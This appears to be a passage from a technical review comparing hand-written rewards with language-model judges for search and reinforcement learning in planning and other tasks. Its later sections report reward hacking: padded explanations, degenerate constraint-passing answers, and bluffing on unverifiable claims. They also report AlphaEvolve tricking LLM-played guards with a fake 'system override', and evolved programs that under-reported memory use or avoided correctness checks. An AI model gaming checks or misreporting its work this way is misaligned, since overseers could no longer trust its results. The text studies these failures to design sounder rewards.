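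The goal count does this in the blocks problem. With the count as the potential and no discounting, the policy gains 0.5 when it stacks B on C too early, which is the trap, and loses 0.5 when it lifts B off again. Leaving the trap therefore looks like a mistake. The policy can learn that it isn't one only by reaching the goal, and the shaping has made that less likely. The block heuristic would instead give a reward of −1 for stacking B on C in the trap and +1 for putting C on the table.

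Training can also stop at a policy that no small change improves, or run out of budget. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, none of the nine methods that Shuhailo and colleagues tested solved more than 5.1 percent of the problems, although shaping left the best policy unchanged there too.

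## Experiments that compare the two rewards on the same tasks

To learn which reward will solve more problems on a given budget, a designer has to run the same search with the same language model on the same problems and change only the reward. A proof that the search is sound doesn't answer this question. The designer also has to score the results with a measure other than the two rewards, because a search tends to do well on the score it maximises. Few experiments meet all these conditions.

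### Swapping rewards in one Blocksworld search

Hao and colleagues came close to comparing the two rewards on the same tasks in 2023 with Reasoning via Planning, their Monte Carlo tree search for language models. They tested it with LLaMA-33B, an early open model, on Blocksworld problems with up to five blocks. With 20 simulations per problem, the search solved every problem that needed two actions, 88 percent of those that needed four and 42 percent of those that needed six.

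Prompting the same model for a whole plan solved 17, 2 and 0 percent of the problems. Sampling ten plans and counting a problem as solved if any of them worked raised the figures only to 23, 7 and 0 percent. Best-of-10 could not have done better even with a perfect reward, so most of the gain came from working step by step, though the search also had a list of legal actions, which the sampled plans did not.

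Three of the rewards were switched on and off to see which mattered. The explicit reward counts the goal conditions met and adds a large bonus when all of them are met. The judge reward, self-evaluation, is the model's probability of answering "Yes" when the program asks it whether a step is correct. The third reward is the action's likelihood.

| Rewards used | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
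| Self-evaluation | 14% |
| Goal conditions | 21% |
| Action likelihood | 46% |
| Action likelihood and goal conditions | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

Search solved 21 percent of the problems with the explicit reward and 14 percent with the judge, a difference that is probably too small to mean much. Hao and colleagues do not say which problems they used, but the 88 percent matches their main result on the 57 four-action problems, and all six figures correspond to whole numbers out of 57. If they used those problems, search solved 12 with the explicit reward and 8 with the judge, which could easily be chance, and adding self-evaluation to the other two rewards solved two more.

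The increase from 46 to 88 percent is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from selecting valid plans once they were found rather than from guiding the search toward them. The goal reward includes the bonus for meeting every condition, so removing the reward also removed the goal test. The search could then find a valid plan and still return a different one with a higher likelihood. Keeping the bonus in every run would have separated the two effects.

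The 21 percent is easier to interpret because, with the bonus in place, the search returned any plan that seemed to reach the goal. In most of the failures, it probably never found such a plan. That fits the three-block problem, where the goal count gives the search no guidance at first. The likelihood distinguishes between actions with the same goal count, which may be why the two rewards work so well together.

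Hao and colleagues attribute the weak self-evaluation to the task, because judging a block move requires planning several moves ahead, whereas an arithmetic slip is visible in the step itself. They tested this on 300 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, with a baseline reward that measured how often repeated answers to a sub-question agreed. Adding self-evaluation raised accuracy from 35.0 to 41.0 percent with a single simulation, but only from 49.0 to 50.3 percent, or four questions, with ten simulations and a vote over the answers. Adding the action likelihood instead of self-evaluation lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.3 percent in the ten-simulation setup.

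The mathematics test had no goal count, so it does not compare an explicit reward with a judge. Both tests also used a weak judge, a single next-word probability from a 2023 model. Bohnet and colleagues got far better results from newer models that had the formal rules and checked a plan action by action.

### Catalysts ranked by simulated energies

CHEMREASONER, by Sprueill and colleagues, searches for catalysts and scores them with energies from a simulator. In an earlier search by some of the same researchers, a language model scored its own suggestions. CHEMREASONER changes the prompt at each step, for instance by asking for low cost or for metals unlike the previous ones. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 then names its top catalysts, and a beam search keeps the six prompts with the highest rewards.

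For questions about binding a molecule to a surface, the reward increases with binding strength. For questions about turning carbon dioxide into methanol or ethanol, the reward for an answer is the average of the pathway score $r(c)$, defined earlier, over its catalysts. That score uses energy jumps as a proxy for reaction barriers, but it leaves out the transition states between intermediates, which real barriers depend on.

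Sprueill and colleagues tested the system on 145 questions. One version drew its prompt changes from a list written by chemists, and the other had the language model plan them. These are the average final rewards with GPT-4:

| Method | Binding (86 questions) | Biofuels (39) | Carbon dioxide (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 0.37 | 2.08 | −0.62 |
| Self-consistency over several answers | 0.73 | 2.08 | −0.54 |
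| Search, experts' list | 1.90 | 3.90 | 0.45 |
| Search, planned by the model | 2.36 | 4.15 | 0.01 |

The search scores highest by a wide margin, but success is measured by the same reward that the search maximised. The reported number of model calls works out to just under 100 answers per question. Even if the simulated energies were pure noise, the best of 100 answers would score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The table therefore shows that the search can raise this reward, not that it finds better catalysts. The experiment also doesn't compare the two rewards, because none of the runs used a language model's scores in the same search.

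Sprueill and colleagues nevertheless claim "stronger, simulation-backed guarantees" for their method. The energies come from a trained network, so the claim depends on how accurate that network is for the catalysts the search selects. They checked this by running density functional theory (DFT) on two of the top candidates for making methanol:

| Catalyst | Intermediate | Network (eV) | DFT (eV) |
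|---|---|---|---|
| Copper-zinc | CO₂ | 0.384 | −0.066 |
| | CHOH | 0.552 | 5.951 |
| | OCHO | 0.577 | 5.836 |
| | OHCH₃ | −1.160 | 2.699 |
| Copper-aluminium-zinc | CO₂ | 0.265 | 6.816 |
| | CHOH | 0.609 | −1.824 |
| | OCHO | −0.125 | 2.820 |
| | OHCH₃ | −1.589 | −5.615 |

The two methods differ by 0.45 to 6.55 electronvolts, and by 3.9 on average. The differences are large enough to change which catalyst wins. If one treats the four rows as the steps of a pathway, the largest upward jump by the network's figures is 0.17 for copper-zinc and 0.34 for copper-aluminium-zinc, so copper-zinc ranks higher. By the DFT figures the jumps are 6.02 and 4.64, and the order reverses. Swapping the two middle intermediates leaves both rankings as they are. (The actual reward uses two pathways of four or five steps, so this is only a rough check.)

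If the network's error were at most $e$, the loss would be guaranteed to be at most $2e$, as with a judge. But if the largest error were 6.55 electronvolts, this bound would allow a loss of up to 13.1 electronvolts, more than six times what the search gained on the biofuel questions.

The DFT figures may also be wrong. The program builds alloys by placing atoms at random in a standard crystal, and Sprueill and colleagues warn that such unrealistic structures can make the calculation unreliable. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the network is wrong, but the top candidates remain unconfirmed and the claimed guarantee unsupported.

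They also point out that the search recommended copper with zinc, and copper with aluminium and zinc, which are the metals in the commercial methanol catalyst. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because in the example run they publish, GPT-4 mentioned in its first answer, before any search, that chemists commonly use zinc with copper for this reaction. The explicit reward would also have marked down the commercial catalyst itself, which consists of copper, zinc oxide and aluminium oxide, because the program penalises any candidate that contains oxygen or more than three elements.

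### Comparing the scores directly

Another approach is to measure how closely each reward tracks progress on the same recorded attempts. Shen and colleagues did this for StateFactory, which uses a language model to extract a state from text and then computes that state's distance to the goal. Their benchmark, RewardPrediction, contains 2,454 attempts from five text environments, including Blocksworld, a shopping website and a text adventure. It pairs expert attempts with a random policy's attempts at the same tasks. The true reward rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the expert's steps and stays at 0 for the random policy.

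The judge saw the goal and the attempt so far and gave a score from 0 to 1. Both methods used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, at the same reasoning setting. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward, where lower is better:

| Environment | Judge | StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 0.366 | 0.285 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 0.391 | 0.288 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.374 | 0.286 |
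| Blocksworld | 0.363 | 0.427 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.115 | 0.201 |
| Average | 0.322 | 0.297 |

The averages are close, corresponding to correlations with the true reward of about 0.79 for the judge and 0.82 for StateFactory. The judge was more accurate in Blocksworld and TextWorld. Shen and colleagues suggest that a judge does well when a task resembles a checklist, as in TextWorld, or when the judge can work backwards from the goal, as in Blocksworld. StateFactory may also have the same weakness as the goal count in Blocksworld, because clearing a block out of the way does not make the state look more like the goal.

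Which reward has the lower overall error depends on the language model. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned less, StateFactory's error was 0.36, while the judge's stayed at 0.324 even on the low setting. With Qwen3-30B, another open model, StateFactory's error was 0.41 with reasoning and 0.55 without. A judge based on the smaller Qwen3-14B had lower errors, 0.349 with reasoning and 0.424 without. This is probably because StateFactory needs the model to write out a correct list of objects and attributes at every step.

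Whether an explicit distance formula beats a judge on text input also depends on how the program represents the state. Comparing the raw text of an observation with the goal gave an error of 0.57, worse than the 0.540 of a naive baseline that assumes steady progress. Having the model summarise the state first reduced the error to 0.43, and splitting the summary into objects reduced it to 0.35. StateFactory beat the judge only when the program also separated each object's attributes.

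The benchmark's true reward may not be the right target for guiding a search. In the three-block problem, it matches the remaining work exactly along the six-action plan. But if a random attempt correctly unstacks C and puts it down, the true reward stays at 0. It also stays at 0 if a random attempt stacks B on C while C is still on A, although the remaining work has grown from six actions to eight. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a reward steers a search away from this mistake, which is much of the purpose of guidance.

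Shen and colleagues did test StateFactory as guidance. They started from ReAct, an agent that alternates written reasoning with actions, and had StateFactory rank several candidate actions at each step. The success rate rose from 34.3 to 56.0 percent in AlfWorld, from 22.6 to 35.0 percent in ScienceWorld and from 85 to 93 percent in Blocksworld. These gains are useful, but the baseline agent had no reward. A judge ranking the same actions might have done as well, particularly in Blocksworld, where its scores were closer to the true reward.

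### Tree search with self-scored steps

In Tree of Thoughts, a language model guides its search by scoring its own partial solutions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared this method with simpler prompting on 50 planning problems, ten of them unsolvable. The language models read each problem in ordinary language, and the validator VAL checked their plans against a formal model they could not see. The scores that guided the search therefore played no part in judging the final plans.

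At each of six levels, the program sampled three continuations of one to three actions for every partial plan. A separate call rated each result from 0 to 10, and the program kept the best two. At the end, the language model completed the best partial plan. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable problems that each method solved:

| | Direct prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Tree of Thoughts |
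|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 62.5 | 35.0 |
| Average tokens per problem | 1,500 | 4,300 | 32,300 |

Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt and did 10 to 15 points worse with three of the four models. With 40 problems, a difference has to reach 25 points to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result is good evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't prove that Tree of Thoughts makes performance worse.

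The judge is one possible cause. Among Flash-Lite's plans for solvable problems, the share in which every action was legal fell from 45 percent with a direct prompt to 17.5 percent with Tree of Thoughts, so the judge's scores did not keep illegal actions out. This also fits the simulations of Chen and colleagues, where tree search helped only once the judge was correct about 90 percent of the time. The search design may also be at fault. Its six levels of up to three actions allow plans of at most 18 actions, and nine of the 40 problems need more. Separating the two causes would require running the same search with an exact check on each partial plan, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did not do.

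Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tested a judge, or critic, that could reject each action an agent proposed before it was carried out. The critic was the same model as the agent, called separately. The agent acted one step at a time, and an illegal action ended the attempt. Illegal actions ended 66 percent of attempts at solvable problems with the critic and 67 percent without it. The critic's rejections also used up the agent's budget of calls, so 15 percent of attempts ran out of calls, compared with 0.6 percent without the critic. Success did not improve for any model. The critic could read the history but could not look up the current state, so it relied on much the same information as the agent. The researchers recommend replacing the critic with a sound validator, though they leave open whether agents would recover after a rejection.

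All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the study deliberately left out models trained for long reasoning. Newer models may judge partial plans much better, but they also need less help on small problems. GPT-5 solved all of Hamm and Ajanovic's Blocksworld problems without a search, so no reward could have improved the result. A useful comparison with current models would need much harder problems.

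Some of the time that tree search takes has little to do with the reward. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) reports that tree search is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler prompting. Li had a model decide at each step whether the search needed to branch. On two sets of mathematics problems, this cut running time by 75 to 85 percent, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Many of the branches that a judge would otherwise have to score were apparently unnecessary.

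### Picking the best of five attempts

Xia and colleagues compared a judge with two trained reward models on nine agent tasks. LLaMA-3-8B was always the policy, and the judge or reward model picked one of its five complete attempts. One reward model was trained to predict, at each step, how well an attempt would turn out. Its training data came from tree searches in three of the environments, which report how far each finished attempt got. Xia and colleagues call this explicit reward modelling, but the scores come from a trained network, not a fixed procedure. The other reward model was trained only on the results of complete attempts.

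The model's single most likely attempt scored 52.7 overall. Picking the best of five attempts raised this to 61.5 with the step-level reward model and 54.7 with the other reward model, while the judge's choices scored 52.1. The judge was a prompted 8-billion-parameter model with no training on these tasks. It did slightly better than either reward model at looking up information with tools (83.1). It did worst relative to the single attempt on science experiments, where its choices scored 29.3 and the single attempt scored 48.5.

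The result was different on PDDL games, the task closest to formal planning, which neither reward model was trained on. A single attempt scored 37.7. Selecting among five attempts lowered the score to 33.3 with the step-level reward model and 22.9 with the judge. Some of that loss may come from the samples, since five varied attempts can be worse on average than the most likely one. Using the step-level model to guide a beam search instead raised the score to 41.4, but required many more samples.

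These experiments show that feedback from real outcomes made a small scorer more useful, but not how well a hand-written distance to the goal would have worked. The score on the PDDL games measures the share of each task completed, not how many plans were valid.

### Training on a validator's verdicts

In planning, the most direct comparison for reinforcement learning would train the same model twice, once with rewards from a plan validator and once with rewards from a language model judge. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports the validator half of this comparison. The experiments used a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 40,000 problems with worked plans from ten planning domains. After learning to imitate the plans for three epochs (passes through the data), the model produced valid plans for 82.9 percent of new problems in those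 domains but for none of the problems in two other domains.

They then took a model trained by imitation for one epoch and trained it with GRPO for another, using VAL to compute the reward. An untrained model would have succeeded too rarely to learn from this reward. Reinforcement learning levelled off after about half as many epochs as imitation, and the model's success rate in the familiar domains was around 80 percent. The model still solved nothing in the two unfamiliar domains. It therefore trained faster with an exact reward but did not learn to plan in general.

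VAL is exact about whether a plan works, but the designers chose how to score the failures:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan that reaches the goal | 1.0 |
| Legal actions, goal not reached | 0.1 |
| Unreadable plan or other failure | 0 |
| An action whose preconditions fail | −0.1 |

An unreadable plan therefore ranks above a readable one with a single illegal action. GRPO amplifies this because it rescales the rewards within each group of three plans. If one plan is unreadable and the other two contain an illegal action, the unreadable plan gets an advantage of 1.41, the same as a valid plan would in its place. In the three-block problem, a plan that only unstacks C gets 0.1, while a plan with five correct actions and an illegal sixth loses 0.1.

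(The list of training settings includes a top-k of 1. Taken literally, this would leave only the likeliest token at each step, so all three plans would be identical and GRPO would learn nothing. It may be a misprint.)

Belcamino and colleagues report one run per method and did not train a model on a judge's verdicts. Their experiment can't show whether a judge would have been worse, or whether the failure on new domains comes from the reward, the small model or the training data. Imitation also failed on new domains, so the reward is unlikely to be the main cause.

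### Judges against rule-based checks in mathematics

There are direct comparisons in mathematics, although they concern final answers, not plans. *Silence the Judge* (2026) compares three rewards for GRPO training on the GSM8K and MATH question sets: a GPT-4o judge, a rule-based check, and a score for how close an output's internal representation lies to the centre of its group. The third method matched or beat the accuracy of the other two, and training with it was about twice as fast as with the judge. The rule-based check used about as many resources as the third method and far fewer than the judge, which is a reason to prefer it to the judge for questions with simple known answers.

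The strongest evidence for judges comes from problems whose answers are hard to compare by rule. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets or piecewise functions. The same answer can be written in many ways. For example, a function that equals $x$ for positive numbers and $-x$ otherwise is the same as $|x|$, but a program that compares expressions may not recognise this.

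Researchers collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's model o3 and math-verify, a common rule-based checker, disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference. According to human labels, o3 was right and math-verify was wrong in 158 of them. These counts don't give either checker's overall error rate, because they leave out every answer on which both made the same mistake.

Aggarwal and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on a language model's comparisons of several answers. Their method did better than training with either a reward model that outputs a single number or a rule-based verifier. It did so on mathematics and physics, including problems whose answers are easy to check, and on instruction-following tasks with no reference answer.

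However, Aggarwal and colleagues had first trained the winning language model to assess answers from the policy it would later teach. It did better in that role than models that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The training used verifiable rewards, so it relied on answers that a program could check. The result therefore supports trained reward models more than prompted judges.

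Aggarwal and colleagues used o3 to grade the final test problems with complex answers, so a policy could raise its score by writing answers that language models tend to accept. Some of their other results are less open to this bias. When they trained four models on similar problems, with a language model checking answers against a reference, scores also rose by 7.5 to 17.5 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with numerical answers.

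A rule-based checker such as math-verify has to match equivalent answers that are written differently, and it fails when its rules don't cover the form of an answer. Formal planning avoids this problem because VAL doesn't need a reference plan, so it accepts valid plans whether they are standard or unfamiliar.

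## How explicit rewards fail

An explicit reward can steer a model towards bad outputs even when a program computes it correctly. This happens when the rule leaves out something the designer wants, or gives too much credit for something the model can easily do. For example, the goal count rewards the gripper for stacking B on C too early, and a bonus for each step of progress can reward an agent for going in circles.

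### Meeting the constraint without answering the request

Some instructions include a constraint that a program can check, such as a demand for exactly five numbers. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) combined ordinary requests with one or more such constraints and studied what happens when the program checks only the constraints. When the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro got one request on its own, three language model judges gave its answer an average of 9.33 out of 10 for quality. With the five-number constraint added, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but got 2.00 from the judges.

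Training on such a check makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues used GRPO to train three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them both with and without written reasoning. The reward was the share of constraints met. Averaged over the five set-ups, the score for meeting constraints on new prompts rose from 26.98 to 44.93 percent, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so the difficulty of meeting constraints doesn't fully explain the loss. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the quality, but the drop in answer length is consistent with its ratings. The smallest model's average answer shrank from 485 to 152 tokens.

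Bayes' rule shows what the reward leaves out. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(y\mid x,c)\ \propto\ p(c\mid x,y)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The check is a proxy for the first factor, which concerns the constraints, but the reward has no term for $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the answer given the request alone. That probability would be very low for a reply of only five numbers to a request for an explanation.

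Adding a bonus for this probability, computed with the model as it was before training, is an obvious correction, but it also rewards repetitive text, which is highly predictable. With the bonus, the smallest model's answers grew to 1,677 tokens and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than the 2.16 from training on the check alone.

CALIF, the method Yoon and colleagues propose, instead rewards answers whose probability is in the normal range. The original model answers each prompt with and without the constraints, and the probabilities of these two answers set the lower and upper limits. An answer whose probability is within the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the limits gets only the constraint reward, and an answer above them gets no reward.

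CALIF raised the constraint score to 34.64 percent and left quality at 4.59. Its gain in constraint score was less than half that of the plain check, but many of the plain check's extra passes were poor answers. On prompts where a model went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points with the plain check and by 0.28 with CALIF. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model did not work as well as CALIF. For the smallest model, the penalty that restored quality to 3.98 also removed nearly all the gain in constraints met.

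### A task with an exactly computable true reward

Yoon and colleagues had to rely on judges to measure quality. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, instead chose a task where a program can compute the true reward for every output. The task is to explain the decisions of an authorization policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks a software agent's request to use a tool. (They call this list a gate, which avoids confusion with the policy in reinforcement learning.)

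Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the type of login and whether the message contains passwords. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can tabulate every decision. The language model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision.

A set of features is sufficient if it settles the decision regardless of the other features' values. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Suppose a gate blocks every email that sends passwords to a public website, and no other rule applies. The tool, the destination and the passwords then form a minimal sufficient reason, and the user's role is irrelevant.

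The exact reward compares the features an explanation cites with these reasons. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall $R$ is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The reward is

$$r^*=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then damaged this reward in seven ways, each meant to imitate a shortcut that designers take:

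- The outcome-only version checks the decision word and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency version checks how far the cited features settle the decision.
- The recall-only version drops precision.
- The noisy version randomly changes which features count as cited.
- The coarse version cannot tell similar features apart.
- The stale version uses a gate with one rule missing.
- The judge version has a language model, Claude Haiku, identify the cited features.

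One can audit a damaged reward before training a model on it. A program, rather than a model in training, writes explanations with known citations. Some cite a full minimal reason, half of one, every feature, or only irrelevant features. Others give only the decision or get the decision wrong. The audit measures the damaged reward's selection error and whether the reward overrates or underrates explanations on average.

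In the first audit, the outcome-only check had a selection error of 50.4 percent, because it gives good and bad explanations the same score when both reach the right decision. The sufficiency check had a selection error of 20.8 percent. Deleting one important rule changed 10.1 percent of all decisions but produced a selection error of only 4.2 percent.

### Padding an explanation with irrelevant reasons

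All training runs started from the same copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write such explanations. Its true reward before these runs was 0.731. Each run lasted 150 steps, and the table gives the true reward afterwards on 96 cases from four new gates. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two separate runs.

| Reward used for training | Selection error | Average overrating | True reward after training |
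|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 20.9% | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 19.3% | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 45.3% | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% of features | 8.0% | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% of features | 19.2% | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% of features | 35.1% | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Stale gate | 6.6% | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse features | 3.6% | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
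| Judge | 9.0% | −0.067 | 0.865 |

(The selection errors here come from a second audit, which covers the gates used for training and includes the judge. Arunkumar and colleagues ran it after these training runs, so for this table it explains the results more than it predicts them.)

Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. With the sufficiency check, the reported reward reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The true reward fell further in the second run, to 0.639.

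The model raised its reward by citing irrelevant features. Adding a feature to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient, so the sufficiency check does not penalize this padding. One late explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall 1, which gives a true reward of 0.55, but it scored 1.00 on the sufficiency check. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations got slightly shorter over the same period, so a monitor that looked only for longer answers would have missed the padding.

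Recall-only training led to the same behaviour, with a reported reward of 0.974 and a true reward of 0.692. Both rewards overrate explanations that cite too much, and the model could easily learn to write them. Penalizing irrelevant citations, as the exact reward does, removes the incentive.

### A check that nearly every output passes

The outcome-only check failed differently, because the prompt already contains the decision and almost every explanation states it correctly and gets a reward of 1. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, and 137 of the 150 steps had none. Even if each output has a 99 percent chance of passing, all eight outputs pass in 92 percent of groups.

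The true reward ended at 0.714, about where it started, while the score on the check was a perfect 1.000. A run with so few updates can still get worse. In one run of a later replication, the true reward ended 0.094 below that of a model trained on the exact reward, and the outcome-only check showed no problem.

If a check covers everything the designer wants, a perfect score means that the model has learned the task, and further training needs harder problems. A check fails when it ignores something the model still has to learn. In the blocks problem, once all sampled plans reach the goal, the model cannot learn from the goal test to avoid wasted moves. Some training programs skip groups with identical rewards and sample new ones, which saves computation, but the check still provides no more information about the reasons.

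### Which errors did harm, and how far the result extends

Training can succeed even when the reward is a very inaccurate measure of absolute quality. At the end of training, the stale gate gave rewards of only 0.62 and 0.46, but the true rewards were 0.875 and 0.840, as good as with the exact reward. The gate mostly ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

The same applies to the judge, which ended at 0.865. Arunkumar and colleagues had expected trouble because the judge overrated the model's explanations at the start, but its low selection error predicted the outcome better. The judge only had to list the features an explanation cited, though, and the exact program computed the reward from that list, so the reward is a hybrid, like StateFactory. One harmless run of this kind is weak evidence about a judge that has to give an overall score without knowing the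 correct reasons.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with exact training, by

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ the share of steps in which the rewards in a group differ. The fitted $\beta$ was 1.81 for rewards that overrate on average and 0.77 for those that underrate. A plausible reason is that an overrating reward draws the model towards a particular bad behaviour, while an underrating one mostly wastes good examples.

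In a second version of the training program, the sufficiency check again did damage in all ten runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the damage was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Differences in model, numerical precision and number of trainable parameters did not account for the gap. A designer can therefore use the audit to identify a reward that may do harm, but can't yet use it to estimate how much.

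The study is also limited in scale. The trained models had at most about 4 billion parameters, all the training results come from one type of task, and the judge, recall-only and outcome-only results each come from a single original run. A phrase-matching program determines which features an explanation cites, and no person checked its results.

Even the exact reward may be incomplete. On five real authorization policies, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest score, 0.779, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Some real policies have only three to five features, so citing nearly all of them lowers precision only slightly. A designer who wants short explanations would need to include brevity in the reward.

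### Paying for a claim that nobody can check

A validator can confirm that a plan works, but not that a problem has no plan. A designer who wants the model to report unsolvable problems may reward that answer without verifying it. Suppose a valid plan earns a reward of 1 and the answer "no plan exists" earns 0.5. A model that finds a valid plan in 30 percent of its attempts would then get a higher average reward by declaring every problem unsolvable.

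Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this incentive. In their programming task, a model can call a program correct, for a reward of $b$ that requires no evidence. It can also call the program buggy and supply an input that exposes the bug, which earns $r$ if the input works. On a buggy program, calling it correct is a bluff that always pays $b$. If the model's inputs work with probability $p$, an honest attempt pays $pr$ on average, so the simplest prediction is that honesty survives training if

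$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

They tested this on two code models, on logic problems and on school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". They define collapse as giving the honest verdict in at most 20 percent of the cases where a bluff was possible. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, but most runs with a ratio well below 1 did. Some runs just below 1 avoided it because the model got better at finding evidence before bluffs replaced its attempts to do so. When the researchers instead gave rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start, improvement did not increase the reward, and all of those runs collapsed.

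Raising the reward for honest attempts indefinitely does not help either. At a ratio of 3, both code models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. Starting training at a high ratio and then lowering it worked better. On the harder logic problems, this kept the model at least 67 percent honest at a ratio of 0.92. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to between 4 and 15 percent and recovered to at most 47 percent. All these models were small, and the training omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which shifts the threshold.

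### Loopholes found by program search

Program search can find flaws in an explicit reward, because it may run thousands of candidates and build on the highest-scoring ones. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model rewrites programs and a coded evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator.

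Loopholes can arise when a condition should hold everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points. If it tests whether a function is positive at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, then $\cos(20\pi x)$ passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. Rounding errors can create similar loopholes. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator they call leaky, which used ordinary rounded arithmetic, with a slower one that used exact fractions.

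An evaluator can also test the wrong range of cases. For a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a construction that works for every whole number, but the score used only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. Georgiev and colleagues examined one of them, and it performed unevenly on other numbers.

In their strangest case, the evaluator used cheap language models to play the guards in a logic puzzle. The evolved program questioned the guards, who might lie, then opened a door to win up to $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a correct strategy that should always have won the full amount, but the evaluator undervalued it at $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. After further search, AlphaEvolve won $110 every time by manipulating the guards with a fake "system override" that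 ordered them to tell the truth.

Searches for faster software have exploited simpler oversights. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules about which stored entries a language model should keep when memory is short. Two evolved programs kept all the entries, and the evaluator did not count how many they kept. In *Vulcan* (2025), new caching rules appeared to be 3 to 5.1 percent better than a standard one, partly because the programs under-reported how much extra data they stored. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted its system for speeding up graphics-processor code had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check.

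In these three cases, the evaluator relied on something the candidate program controlled, such as the length of its output or its report of memory use. A plan validator avoids this by computing every state itself from the formal rules. If it accepted a plan's own description of the final position, a search could succeed by producing a false description.

These examples don't show how common such gaps are, but *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. Most such tasks have hand-written checks. Leading models given only the task description could exploit the checks in 323 tasks, or 16 percent.

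### The case for judges

The strongest reason to use a judge is that nobody can write down every requirement in advance. A judge can recognise "No. 0 1 2 3 4," as a useless answer without a rule that forbids it. In Yoon and colleagues' work, judges detected a loss of quality that the constraint score missed.

A judge can also look at how a program got its score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a program-search system in which a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes the evaluator. If the agent flags the code as exploiting the evaluator, the search doesn't build new programs from it. Without this check, a single cheating program with an inflated score can take over the whole population.

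The argument is most convincing for requirements that are hard to turn into code, such as whether an answer is helpful. If the problem is programs that store too many entries, a line of code that counts the entries is a better guard than a judge. Judges also have loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, which ended up exploiting errors in the reward model that scored the responses.

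### Stricter checks and hidden tests

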